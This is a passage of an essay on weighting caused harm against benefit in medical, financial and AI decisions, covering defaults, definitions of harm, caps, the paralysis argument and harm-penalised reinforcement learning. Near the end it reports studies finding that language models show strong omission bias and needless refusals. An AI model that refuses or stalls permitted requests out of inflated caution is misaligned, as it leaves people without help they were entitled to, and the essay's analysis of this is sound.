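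Surveys can show which answers are too unstable to count under either view, though they can't settle that dispute. Baron and Leshner define values as what people endorse on reflection. A weight that rises from 1.8 to 3.1 because someone mentions an undetectable chemical doesn't look like a value in this sense, unless the respondent can explain why the chemical matters. A refusal that disappears once the respondent thinks of a counterexample isn't a value either. But about a third of the items that Baron and Leshner challenged remained protected, and many people kept a weight near 2. The experiments don't show that these people were confused.

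Even if the weight a person puts on harm is stable, it may justify only decisions about how that person is treated. Baron's *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* describes moralistic goals, which people try to impose on others regardless of what is good for those others. Ritov and Baron's students set almost the same limit on vaccine deaths for a law covering every child as for a child of their own. A government that used their average weight of 1.7 for the law would reject a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, and four more children in every 10,000 would die than if it had accepted the vaccine. The voters may sincerely want this, but the children who would die are too young to have been asked.

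## Why a number set for one case does not carry over to another

Even if doctors, patients and regulators all adopted w = 3, they would still disagree about which drugs to use. The weight multiplies an amount of caused harm, and that amount depends on the default action, the definition of harm, assumptions that no trial can test, and how harms to different people add up. Changing any of these can reverse a decision while w stays the same.

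### The default action

Strzalecki demonstrates the problem with four decisions about two drugs. Drug A saves 10% of patients and drug B saves 20%.

| Decision | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, the older drug | B, the newer drug |
| 2 | B, the older drug | A, the newer drug |
| 3 | no treatment | B |
| 4 | no treatment, but the patient takes A at home | B |

In decision 1, the case of the dominated drug, anyone with w above 2.25 stays with A if the outcomes are independent. Decision 2 has the same drugs and patients, but B came first. Switching to A would save 8% of patients and kill 18%, so the same person stays with B. Two hospitals with w = 3 would therefore use different drugs because of the order in which chemists discovered them. Strzalecki calls this status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is already in place.

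An older drug can deserve more trust because it has usually been through more trials, and a new one may have side effects that take years to appear. These are reasons to doubt the estimate that B saves 20%, and Strzalecki thinks a decision-maker should model them explicitly. They don't justify a higher weight on harm once we accept the estimate.

A decision-maker could avoid the bias by always counting deaths caused by drug B for more than deaths caused by drug A, whichever drug was discovered first. The choices would then be consistent, but the decision-maker would be giving up lives because of a chemical difference between the drugs, which has even less to do with "do no harm" than the date of discovery.

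Strzalecki grants that there may be a case for extra weight on harm in decision 3, where the default is no intervention. Decision 4, which uses a self-medicating patient to separate ethical from legal caution, makes that weight hard to interpret. Suppose untreated patients survive 10% of the time, just as they would on A. With independent outcomes, B then saves 18% of patients and kills 8% in both decisions, yet the ethical reason to withhold it is much weaker in decision 4. Strzalecki suggests that the effective weight should approach 1 as self-medication becomes more likely. A doctor who uses w = 3 for patients who would take nothing and w = 1 for those who would take A should prescribe B once the chance of self-medication exceeds 37.5%.

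Richens and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing defaults, though one would help. They leave the choice to the practitioner and say that the wording of a question usually implies it. In one of their examples, a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. They choose no treatment as the default, because the question seems to be about what the drug itself did, and the harm is 0.5. In another example, a doctor neglects to give treatment 1, and the default is what the guidelines require. With that default, the harm in the allergy case would be zero. Both choices are sensible, but they follow different principles, and the guideline default is more favorable to a doctor accused of causing harm.

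In their defence, Richens and colleagues point out that "Was this treatment effective?" also has no answer until we say what we are comparing it with. That is true, but the baseline matters less there. Switching the comparison from a placebo to an older drug changes the average effects of two drugs by the same amount, so the better drug stays ahead. The default likewise doesn't affect the ranking when w = 1, but when w is above 1, changing the default can change which option ranks first.

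The same problem arises outside medicine. In the investment example from the same paper, Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could cancel the investment and return the $80. Compared with leaving the money in the market, cancelling has an expected benefit of about $31 and an expected harm of about $51. If Alice had instead kept the $80 in cash and the assistant were considering the same investment, investing would have an expected benefit of about $51 and an expected harm of about $31. An assistant with w above about 1.65 would therefore leave the money wherever it already was.

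### Two counts of the same deaths

People who agreed on a default would still dispute what counts as harm. For the two treatments that open *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16% and treatment 2 harms 20%. Both teams start from the same survival rates and treat the patients' responses as independent.

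The two figures for treatment 2 differ because only one includes the patients who would have died anyway. The drug causes a fatal allergic reaction in 20% of those who take it, and half of these patients would otherwise have died of the disease. Richens and colleagues leave that half out because the drug made them no worse off. Beckers and colleagues include them because the allergic reaction killed them before the disease could.

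The two accounts disagree about treatment 1 because they compare it with different alternatives. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues count no harm, since all of these patients would also have died without treatment. Beckers and colleagues compare treatment 1 with every available option, including treatment 2, which would have saved 80% of those patients. Since 0.8 × 20% is 16%, they conclude that choosing treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. If treatment 2 were unavailable, the harm from treatment 1 would fall to zero, even though the drug and the patients would be the same.

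Beckers and colleagues also replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed. For the two treatments, they set it at the utility of being cured. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) accept that people may disagree about this level and call that a feature of their definition. For example, people who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising them may be disagreeing about the default. This describes the dispute well, but it doesn't tell a hospital which number to choose.

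The choice of default level can decide which option counts as more harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures them completely but carries a small risk of death. If harm is measured as a shortfall from full health, the medicine does more harm than the operation. If the patient has got used to life on the medicine and 0.5 becomes the default, the medicine does no harm and the operation becomes the harmful option.

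A value of λ means little without a definition of harm. Under the formula for harm-penalised utility, treatment 1 beats treatment 2 by 0.1λ with Richens and colleagues' figures, but by only 0.04λ with Beckers and colleagues' figures. At λ = 2, a doctor using Richens and colleagues' figures would accept a harmless version of treatment 1 in place of treatment 2 even if its survival rate were as low as 60%. A doctor using Beckers and colleagues' figures would require about 77%.

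If treatment 2 is the only drug available, the definitions can lead to opposite decisions. On Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor with λ above 3 withholds it. On the other definition, withholding it harms the 40% of patients it would have saved, while giving it harms only 20%, so the doctor gives the drug at any λ. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage. They object that when no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and that they never claimed it was right. That is a fair account of their definition, but a doctor who uses it with λ above 3 still withholds the drug.

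Beckers and colleagues avoid this result, but with a cure as the default, failing to save someone also counts as harm, so λ no longer distinguishes much between killing and letting die. Anyone who chose a high λ because they think killing is worse would have to represent that difference some other way.

Hard cases don't settle which definition is better. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Beckers and colleagues think the drone clearly harmed the refugees, but a simple comparison with the default misses this because they are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing. Richens and colleagues answer with a case in which Alice could give Bob her golf clubs as a present but keeps them. Unknown to her, Eve is about to rob Bob and would not have dared if he had been holding a club. On the definition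 from Beckers and colleagues, Alice harmed Bob by not giving him the clubs.

Richens and colleagues can deal with cases like the drone by ignoring some of an action's consequences, such as its effect on what other people do, but they don't always want to do this. If Alice robs Bob and this keeps Eve from robbing him, they say that Alice harmed him. If she shoots Bob to stop Eve from torturing him to death, they say that in the relevant sense she did not harm him. The two cases have the same causal structure, so the difference can't come from the formula. Someone has to decide which consequences count before the harm can be calculated and multiplied by λ.

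### What the data leave open

A hospital can at least write down its default and its definition of harm. But no trial reveals what share of patients a new drug would kill and the old one would have saved, though that share is a matter of fact.

Return to the drugs that save 10% and 20%, with the older one as the default. The share of patients harmed by switching, h, can be anything from 0 to 10%, which is why the new drug wins at any w below 2. In general, the harmed patients must be among those who survive on the old drug and among those who die on the new one, and there must be enough of them to explain any fall in the survival rate. If the survival rates are s₀ on the old drug and s₁ on the new one, then

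max{0, s₀ − s₁} ≤ h ≤ min{s₀, 1 − s₁}.

For these two drugs, the value of switching is

(10% + h) − w × h = 10% − (w − 1) × h.

When w is above 2, whether switching has positive or negative value depends on h. At w = 3, switching is worth 10 percentage points of survival if h is zero, nothing if h is 5%, and minus 10 points if h is 10%. The trial results are equally consistent with all three values of h, and enrolling more patients would not narrow the range.

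A decision-maker with w above 2 therefore also needs a rule for handling what the trial did not settle. That rule affects how high w can go before the old drug becomes the better choice.

| Rule | Switch to the new drug if |
|---|---|
| Assume that h is as high as possible | w < 2 |
| Assume that survival on one drug is independent of survival on the other | w < 2.25 |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | w < 3 |
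| Assume that h is as low as possible | always |

The rule in the third row, minimax regret, is one that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried in their catheter study. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for someone who knew h. Keeping the old drug carries the most regret if h is zero, when switching would have been worth 10 points. Switching carries the most regret if h is 10%, when the loss is 10 × (w − 2) points. The maximum regret is smaller for switching as long as w is below 3.

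Their formulas imply that, when w is above 1 and treatment has no other drawbacks, a doctor who minimises regret with weight w makes the same choices as a doctor who assumes the worst about h with weight (1 + w)/2. For example, a weight of 3 under the regret rule leads to the same choices as a weight of 2 under the worst-case rule.

Minimax regret is less cautious than assuming the worst, which is why many statisticians prefer it. But it depends only on the extremes of what is possible, not on what is likely. At w = 2.5 it favours the new drug, but if h is really 8%, as it would be with independent outcomes, that choice loses 2 points by the decision-maker's own standard. Minimax regret also doesn't remove the uncertainty. In a simulation by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the true regret stopped falling as the sample grew to 10,000 people when harm and benefit had different weights, but kept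 falling when the weights were equal.

Strzalecki points out that neither the data nor the weight determines which of these rules to use. Each rule reflects its own normative stance, so two people with the same w and the same evidence can reasonably disagree.

Another response is to allow only preferences that a trial can evaluate. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), Benedikt Koch and Kosuke Imai proved that these are exactly the additive ones, whose utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. To see why a penalty on caused harm fails this test, let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if a patient survives on the old and the new drug respectively, and 0 otherwise. The value of switching that patient is

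y₁(1 − y₀) − w × y₀(1 − y₁) = y₁ − w × y₀ + (w − 1) × y₀y₁.

The last term contains the product y₀y₁, which is 1 only for patients who would survive on both drugs. Researchers can't count these patients in a trial. The product disappears only if w = 1.

Deleting the last term would make the utility additive, but the utility would no longer represent an aversion to harm. A patient who would survive on either drug would contribute 1 − w to the value of switching. At w = 3 that is −2, so the utility would penalise the doctor for a switch that does the patient no harm.

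Koch and colleagues have since worked out which preferences lead to additive utilities, some of which are reasonable, such as a fixed cost for using a treatment. But Strzalecki notes that when the only outcomes are life and death, additivity rules out extra weight on caused harm. Requiring additive utilities makes the decision depend only on what we can measure, but in this case it does so by excluding the extra weight that made the problem hard.

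### One victim or many

All of the calculations so far add harms across people as if each unit were interchangeable. The philosopher Alastair Norcross has a puzzle that casts doubt on this, which Beckers and colleagues discuss. Compare three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have a moderate headache.
- Five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Most people think the single death is worse than the headaches, however many headaches there are. The headaches seem worse than the small risks, because people happily take about the same risk when they drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller. But the small risks seem worse than the single death if we imagine a poisonous gas drifting over a city, since we can expect five residents to die. These judgments form a circle in which each event seems worse than the next.

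Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a real circle. People treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of the gas, so they judge two different versions of the third event. Economists and psychologists call this probability weighting. Instead of multiplying a harm by its probability p, people multiply it by a weighted probability g(p), which may be higher or lower than p.

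This is a plausible account of how people react, but a poor basis for policy. Beckers and colleagues imagine a maker of driverless cars choosing whether its cars should drive at the speed limit, with a fatal accident once in a million trips, or 20% slower, with one in two million. Most people prefer the faster car even after hearing the numbers, and a g that rounds both risks down to zero gives the same result. But over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 500 more people, and none of those deaths would enter the calculation. Exaggerating small risks can be just as dangerous. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

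Beckers and colleagues suggest that ignoring familiar risks may sometimes reflect a genuine preference, because people regard the freedom to drive as part of a normal life. We can count that freedom as a benefit of driving without undercounting the deaths.

Probability weighting also changes the effect of w. If g triples a certain small risk, a decision-maker with w = 3 demands nine units of benefit for every unit of expected harm. If g rounds the same risk down to zero, the decision-maker will accept it for any benefit at all.

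The way a risk is spread raises a separate problem. A policy that is certain to kill a particular person has the same expected harm, one death, as a policy that gives each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, but many people find it more troubling to single out a victim. Heidari and colleagues, whose work Beckers and colleagues discuss, propose weighting each person's probability of harm, p, by a function g and adding up the results over everyone affected. They argue that many real policies seem to minimise harm calculated this way, with a g that exaggerates small probabilities.

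In this example, however, such a g gives the wrong ranking. If it turns 1 in 1,000 into 3 in 1,000, the spread-out risk counts as three deaths and the certain death still counts as one, so singling out the victim comes out as the better option. A g that shrinks small probabilities reverses the ranking, but it also makes it acceptable to kill more people as long as the risk to each is small enough.

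Beckers and colleagues sketch a more direct remedy that adds a penalty α whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the population average by more than β. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the average harm is 0.01. If the victims all come from one neighbourhood of 5,000 people, the average there is 0.2, and with β = 0.1 the policy incurs the penalty. If the victims are selected at random from the whole population, the policy almost certainly avoids the penalty.

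The penalty captures a real concern about fairness that λ can't represent, since λ multiplies the same 1,000 units of harm in both cases. But a government would have to choose α, β and a list of protected groups as well as λ. The penalty is also the same size whether a group is slightly over the limit or far over it. And if every available policy puts some group over the limit, the penalty doesn't distinguish between them, and the decision again depends on the total.

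### Capping the harm instead

A cap on the total amount of caused harm still implies a weight, as it did for Scauda and colleagues, and the implied weight changes from case to case. A cap therefore does not avoid the difficulties of using a weight, though a limit of 1% is easier to explain to the public than a value of λ.

Suppose a hospital can choose between two drugs. The gentle drug kills nobody, and 70% of patients who take it survive. The strong drug has a survival rate of 80%, but it kills 10% of the patients who take it, all of whom would have lived without treatment. The hospital caps the deaths its drugs cause at 5% of all patients, so it can give the strong drug to only half of them. The other half get the gentle drug, and 75% survive overall.

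If the hospital raised the cap by one percentage point, it could give the strong drug to another 10% of patients, and overall survival would rise by one point. By keeping the cap at 5%, the hospital refuses to accept one more caused death for one more survivor on balance, so it acts as if λ were at least 1. If it could have set a lower cap but chose not to, it accepted that same trade up to 5%, so it also acts as if λ were at most 1.

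The algebra is the same for any cap. Let U be the survival rate, H the expected harm and c the cap. To maximise U while keeping H at or below c, mathematicians maximise

U − μ × (H − c),

where μ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount by which the best achievable U would rise if the cap were one unit higher. Because c is a constant, this is the same as maximising U − μ × H, which is harm-penalised utility with λ = μ. In an appendix, Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same connection for a policy that minimises the number of patients who miss a useful treatment while capping the number who receive a harmful one. When the comparison is with treating everyone or treating no one, each cap corresponds to a particular ratio between the value of avoiding harm and the value of providing benefit.

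Now suppose the gentle drug's survival rate is 60% instead of 70%, and the cap is still 5%. Loosening the cap by one point would raise overall survival by two points, so λ = 2. If the gentle drug's survival rate were 79%, λ would be 0.1. The hospital applies the same 5% cap each time, but its implied weight on a caused death varies from w = 1.1 to w = 3, depending only on the gentle drug's survival rate. A cap above 10% would have no effect in any of these cases, so λ would be zero.

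*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that helps people classify images by giving them a shortlist of possible labels and requiring them to choose from it. A good shortlist removes tempting wrong answers. But if the right answer is missing, someone who would have found it without help will get it wrong. The user chooses a cap on this harm, and the method uses people's unaided answers to find shortlist settings that stay within the cap on average.

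The method assumes that a person who would pick the right label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter one that contains it. Nobody can test this assumption directly. Without it, a shortlist can do harm even when it includes the right label. A weaker assumption, which experiments can check, gives only an upper and a lower bound on the harm, and Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between them was often large.

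The study tested caps on harm of 1% and 5% on noisy photographs from 16 categories, using tens of thousands of answers from 145 people working without help. It then used a second set of 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had worked with shortlists. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and there was a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding harm. On the noisiest photographs, the settings with the highest accuracy all exceeded the 1% cap.

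So a user who caps harm at 1% gives up some accuracy, and the amount determines the implied weight on harm. Suppose the best system under the cap is right 80% of the time, and a system that does 5% harm is right 82% of the time. By rejecting the second system, the user gives up two points of accuracy to avoid four points of harm, which implies λ of at least 0.5 and w of at least 1.5. If the second system were right 88% of the time, the same cap would imply w of at least 3.

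The cap also counts all mistakes equally. Straitouri and colleagues mention this as a limitation and would like to weigh mistakes by their consequences. Equal counting hardly matters for photographs of animals and household objects, but a 1% cap on a system that shortlists diagnoses would treat a missed cancer like a missed case of eczema. To correct this, the user would have to decide how many missed cases of eczema are as bad as one missed cancer.

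## What happens when the weight is too low or too high

A decision-maker who can't establish the right λ can still work out the consequences of using a wrong one. In some decisions a small error in λ reverses the choice, while in others an error of a factor of ten makes little noticeable difference. Richens and colleagues give an example of each.

### A gamble and a dose

In the investment example, Alice's $80 stake has an expected return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can cancel the investment, multiply it by any number K up to 20, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

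An assistant with λ = 0 multiplies the stake by 20, because this raises the expected return from $100 to $2,000. But the return is negative about 16% of the time, and Alice then loses 20 times as much as she otherwise would, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000.

To find the expected harm, let Y be the return if the assistant does nothing. Multiplying it by K makes Alice worse off only when Y is negative, and then by K − 1 times the loss. When a normal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation of $100, the average of max{0, −Y} is

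100 × [φ(1) − Φ(−1)] = 100 × (0.2420 − 0.1587) = $8.33,

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(−1) is the area under it to the left of −1. The expected harm is therefore 8.33 × (K − 1), which comes to about $158 when K = 20.

The harm-penalised utility of multiplying by K is 100K − λ × 8.33 × (K − 1). Each step up in K adds $100 of return and $8.33 of harm. If λ is below 100/8.33, or 12.0, every step is worth taking, and if λ is above 12.0, none is. The clever trade is worth $110 and harms nobody, so the assistant switches to it slightly sooner, when

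2,000 − 158.3λ = 110, or λ ≈ 11.9.

Richens and colleagues get the same switching point in an appendix. (They also write that above 12.0 the best multiple is 0. It is 1, but this makes no difference because the trade beats both.) An assistant with λ = 11 makes the largest bet available, an assistant with λ = 12 settles for $10, and no value of λ leads to a choice in between.

Other kinds of caution do lead to moderate bets. An assistant that subtracts 0.001 times the variance multiplies the stake by 5, and one that subtracts 0.0025 times the variance multiplies it by 2. A $50 cap on expected harm would limit the multiple to 7.

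The second example concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues use a model, fitted to the results of several trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptom score will improve at each dose. The average improvement levels off as the dose rises and peaks at 19.3 mg a day. Patients respond differently, and the drug harms those whose symptoms end up worse than they would have been without it. Putting the published parameters into the model gives these results:

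| λ | Best dose, mg a day | Average improvement, points | Expected harm, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.39 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 320 | 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

Richens and colleagues point out that a lower dose can reduce harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. That dose is in the last row of the table and requires a λ of about 320. The best dose in milligrams is "highly sensitive" to λ, as they say, but patients would barely notice the difference, because they would lose a tenth of a point when λ goes from 0 to 100.

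In the investment example, benefit and harm rise in a fixed proportion, so all the multiples become unattractive at the same value of λ. Near the best dose of aripiprazole, whereas the improvement hardly changes with the dose, the harm rises steeply, so each increase in λ lowers the best dose a little further.

Choosing the wrong λ matters much more in Alice's case than in the patient's. If the right λ is 0 and the decision-maker uses 100, the patient loses about 1% of the improvement, while Alice loses $1,890 of an expected $2,000. If the right λ is 100 and the decision-maker uses 0, harm-penalised utility is 9.9 instead of 10.2 for the patient and −$13,830 instead of $110 for Alice.

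Richens and colleagues chose the λ values 0, 10 and 100 to illustrate the method and did not derive them. The choice hardly affects the dose, but the model counts only worse symptoms as harm. If it also included side effects such as restlessness, the expected harm would be larger and the choice of λ might matter more.

### As the penalty grows

As λ rises, the default keeps the same harm-penalised utility, while the value of every harmful action falls. If action a has expected harm h, and b is an alternative that harms nobody, a decision-maker prefers b once

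λ > (E[U(a)] − E[U(b)]) / h.

With a limited number of options, there is some λ above which every harmful action loses to a harmless one, so the decision-maker takes the best action that harms nobody. For Alice's assistant that is the $10 trade, and for a doctor with both drugs it is treatment 1. If every action except the default risks harm, the decision-maker takes the default. For example, a doctor who has only treatment 2 available leaves the patient untreated when λ is above 3.

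A dose can instead shrink gradually as λ rises. In the aripiprazole model, the doctor would keep prescribing some of the drug until λ reached about a billion, because a tiny dose has only about a 3 in 100 million chance of making the symptoms worse, which is too small for any trial to check.

Almost all real actions carry some risk, so a very high λ means following the default almost every time, even if many people die under it.

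### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) claims that ordinary moral constraints on doing harm already lead to this kind of inaction in everyday life. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. That child will in turn change the timing of other people's lives.

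The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of these extra drivers will be in a fatal crash. Over the centuries, your shopping trip will cause many deaths and prevent about as many. You can't foresee who will die or how, but you have good reason to expect some deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket with rolling a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for rolling, but a low total saves someone's life and a high total kills someone. Most people who accept constraints would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. If the comparison holds, it is hard to see why driving to the supermarket would be permissible.

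The argument is even more troubling when we write it with a harm weight. Let B be the value of the groceries, measured in lives, and suppose the trip causes N distant deaths and prevents N others. Its value compared with staying at home is

B + N − (1 + λ) × N = B − λN.

The distant deaths cancel out only when λ = 0, in which case you can go shopping. If N is 100, even λ = 0.01 rules out every trip worth less than one human life. A penalty that seems negligible for a drug with one possible victim is enough to forbid almost everything for an act with hundreds.

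MacAskill and Mogensen don't want anyone to sit still until they starve. They regard the conclusion as absurd, and as evidence against the usual constraints. They consider several ways for a defender of constraints to avoid it:

- **Ignoring effects that nobody can foresee.** The philosopher James Lenman thinks that such effects are usually irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. But if "unforeseeable" means "too improbable to count", the cutoff has to depend on the stakes. A button with a tiny chance of killing one person may be fine to press, and a button with the same chance of killing a million is not.
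- **Ignoring harms that other people's choices bring about.** An arms trader should still refuse to supply a murderous dictator, although it is the dictator who will do the killing.
- **Ignoring harms at the end of a long and complicated chain.** If pressing a button on a box sets off millions of unknown mechanisms and then kills a man in the front row, whoever pressed it killed him.
- **Pointing out that nobody can be worse off for having been born.** Eventually everyone alive will owe their existence to your trip, so the trip can't have harmed them. But this takes hundreds or thousands of years, and until then the new drivers will crash into people who would have existed anyway.

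Sitting still may itself do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than allow them to die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, and admit they are not certain that the argument recommends immobility. The formula for caused harm makes the difficulty worse because it requires a default. If the default is staying at home, shopping incurs the penalty λN. If the default is your normal routine, staying at home incurs the penalty instead, because it changes the distant future just as much. You would then have to follow your routine exactly, which is no more sensible than never moving.

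Another reply, which the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits to David O'Brien, limits constraints to intended harms, as the doctrine of double effect does. This avoids paralysis, since no shopper intends a car crash in the next century. But it would also let a rescuer run over one person on a narrow track to reach five others in time, because that death is a side effect too. Many people who believe in constraints want to forbid this. The post suggests that we may object to the death on the track mainly because we can picture the victim, which would be a poor reason for giving that death more weight than a distant one.

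Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. Going for a drive, for example, is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so on this view it needs no special justification. MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar idea with the example of an ambulance that doesn't brake for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths on board. The ambulance might lower everyone's risk of death in a town, but they still think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

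Unruh's proposal is probably the easiest to combine with a harm weight. We would apply λ only when an action raises somebody's overall risk. But the penalty would then no longer apply in the medical case that motivated it. As long as nobody can tell who is allergic, treatment 2 lowers every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, so a doctor who followed the rule would have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

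MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest making B larger. Someone who works to prevent human extinction or a catastrophic pandemic aims at benefits as far-reaching as the accidental harms, so the harms no longer outweigh everything else. But this justifies only actions that serve the distant future. A person who accepted it would have to organise their whole life around posterity, and could hardly justify ordinary activities such as going to the cinema.

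### Turning up the penalty in an experiment

Statisticians have tested what happens to a computer-generated treatment policy as the penalty on harm rises. In reinforcement learning, software learns from past actions and their results which action to take in each situation. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual goal, so that the software maximises

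outcome − β × the share of people who do worse than under a reference action.

Their β is not the same as λ, because it penalises a scratch as heavily as a death. (In a supplement they also describe a version that multiplies the size of the harm, and there β plays the role of λ.)

The first example has four imaginary patients who need treatment twice. Giving everyone surgery both times produces a total outcome of 30, but each time it leaves half of them worse off than medication would have. Using surgery the first time and medication the second produces a total of 29. The second round of surgery therefore adds 0.25 points per patient and harms half of them, so it is worthwhile only if 0.25 > 0.5β, where β is the weight on harm. When β rises above 0.5, the policy switches to medication for the second treatment.

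In a simulation with 1,000 people and 20 time steps, Li and colleagues tried a range of penalties:

| Policy | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| ignores harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| acts at random | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty removes 44% of the harm and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.5, avoiding each unit of harm reduces the outcome by roughly a hundred times as much as it did with the smallest penalty. Above 0.5, the outcome keeps falling but the harm doesn't change, and at 0.7 people would be better off if the software chose at random.

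Some of the remaining 0.043 may not be harm that the policy caused, because the formula that Li and colleagues print for average harm includes every moment when the riskier action would have been worse, whether or not the policy took it. The formula doesn't affect the measured fall in the outcome. In a second simulation, with more complicated relationships between actions and results, raising β to 0.9 cut harm by 64% and the outcome by 11%, so how much an excessive penalty reduces the outcome varies considerably between problems.

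Li and colleagues also trained policies on the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. If a patient's results under different drugs are unrelated, setting β = 3 lowers these figures to 5.32 and 12.2%, and β = 7 lowers them to 5.10 and 6.5%. These outcomes are 12% and 16% lower than when harm is ignored, though Li and colleagues describe them as comparable. Both harm-weighted policies still did much better than the treatment in the original records, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

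These policies don't always trade outcome for safety at the rate that β prescribes. At β = 3, the policy that ignores harm has a penalised score of 6.06 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26, while the policy trained with that penalty scores 5.32 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96. On these averages, the trained policy's loss in outcome outweighs its reduction in harm, even with harm weighted at β = 3. Part of the gap may arise because training gives later months less weight, and part from errors in learning. A hospital that chose β = 3 after ethical debate could therefore end up with a policy that behaves as if β were higher.

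### Caution in language models

Some behaviour of large language models resembles that of a decision-maker who puts a high weight on caused harm, although the models have no λ that anyone can look up. In one study from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas, some of which set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The models usually favoured doing nothing, and they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

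In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the same preference. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the decision even though the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both tendencies persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

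Inferring a harm weight from these answers would be a mistake. No value of λ fits a model that answers "no" both when asked whether to give a risky drug and when asked whether to withhold it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's choices. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models don't hold up. Developers have also released many models since these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

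To estimate an implied weight, a researcher would have to vary the number of lives at stake, reverse the wording and the order of the options, and check that the model switches its choice at about the same ratio each time. They couldn't infer that ratio from a preference for inaction in a fixed set of dilemmas.

Needless refusals are an everyday example of this problem. The natural default for a chatbot is to refuse, and if refusal is the default, it causes no harm by definition. Suppose 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and answering would keep 20 of them from poisoning themselves but help one to poison somebody else. A chatbot with λ above 19 would refuse. If its developer recorded only the harm that answers cause, the refusal would look like a complete success, because the 20 accidental poisonings would not appear in the record.

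The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few prohibitions for especially high-stakes cases, which apply whatever the benefit. In other cases, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh benefits and harms case by case, and it considers an unhelpful answer a drawback rather than a safe choice.

The constitution's fixed prohibitions resemble an infinite weight on a short list of acts, and the rest of its guidance resembles a finite weight. The finite weight avoids the worst effects of a high λ, since a refusal needs a justification like any other response. The prohibitions still raise the absolutist's difficulty with risk, because somebody has to judge how likely a request must be to fall under a prohibition before the prohibition applies. These comparisons are analogies, and neither the constitution nor the experiments on omission bias measure λ.

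### Finding where the decision flips

Because the consequences of a wrong λ vary so much, it makes sense to examine the decision before debating the value of λ. An analyst can calculate each option's expected utility and expected harm, raise λ from zero, note where the best option changes, and then check whether any defensible value of λ lies near that point.

Imagine a committee whose members agree only that λ should be between 0 and 5.

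| Decision | Where the choice changes | Does the committee need to agree on λ? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of aripiprazole | gradually | no, the patient barely notices |
| Twentyfold bet or $10 trade | λ = 11.9 | no, every member picks the bet |
| Treatment 2 or no treatment | λ = 3 | yes |

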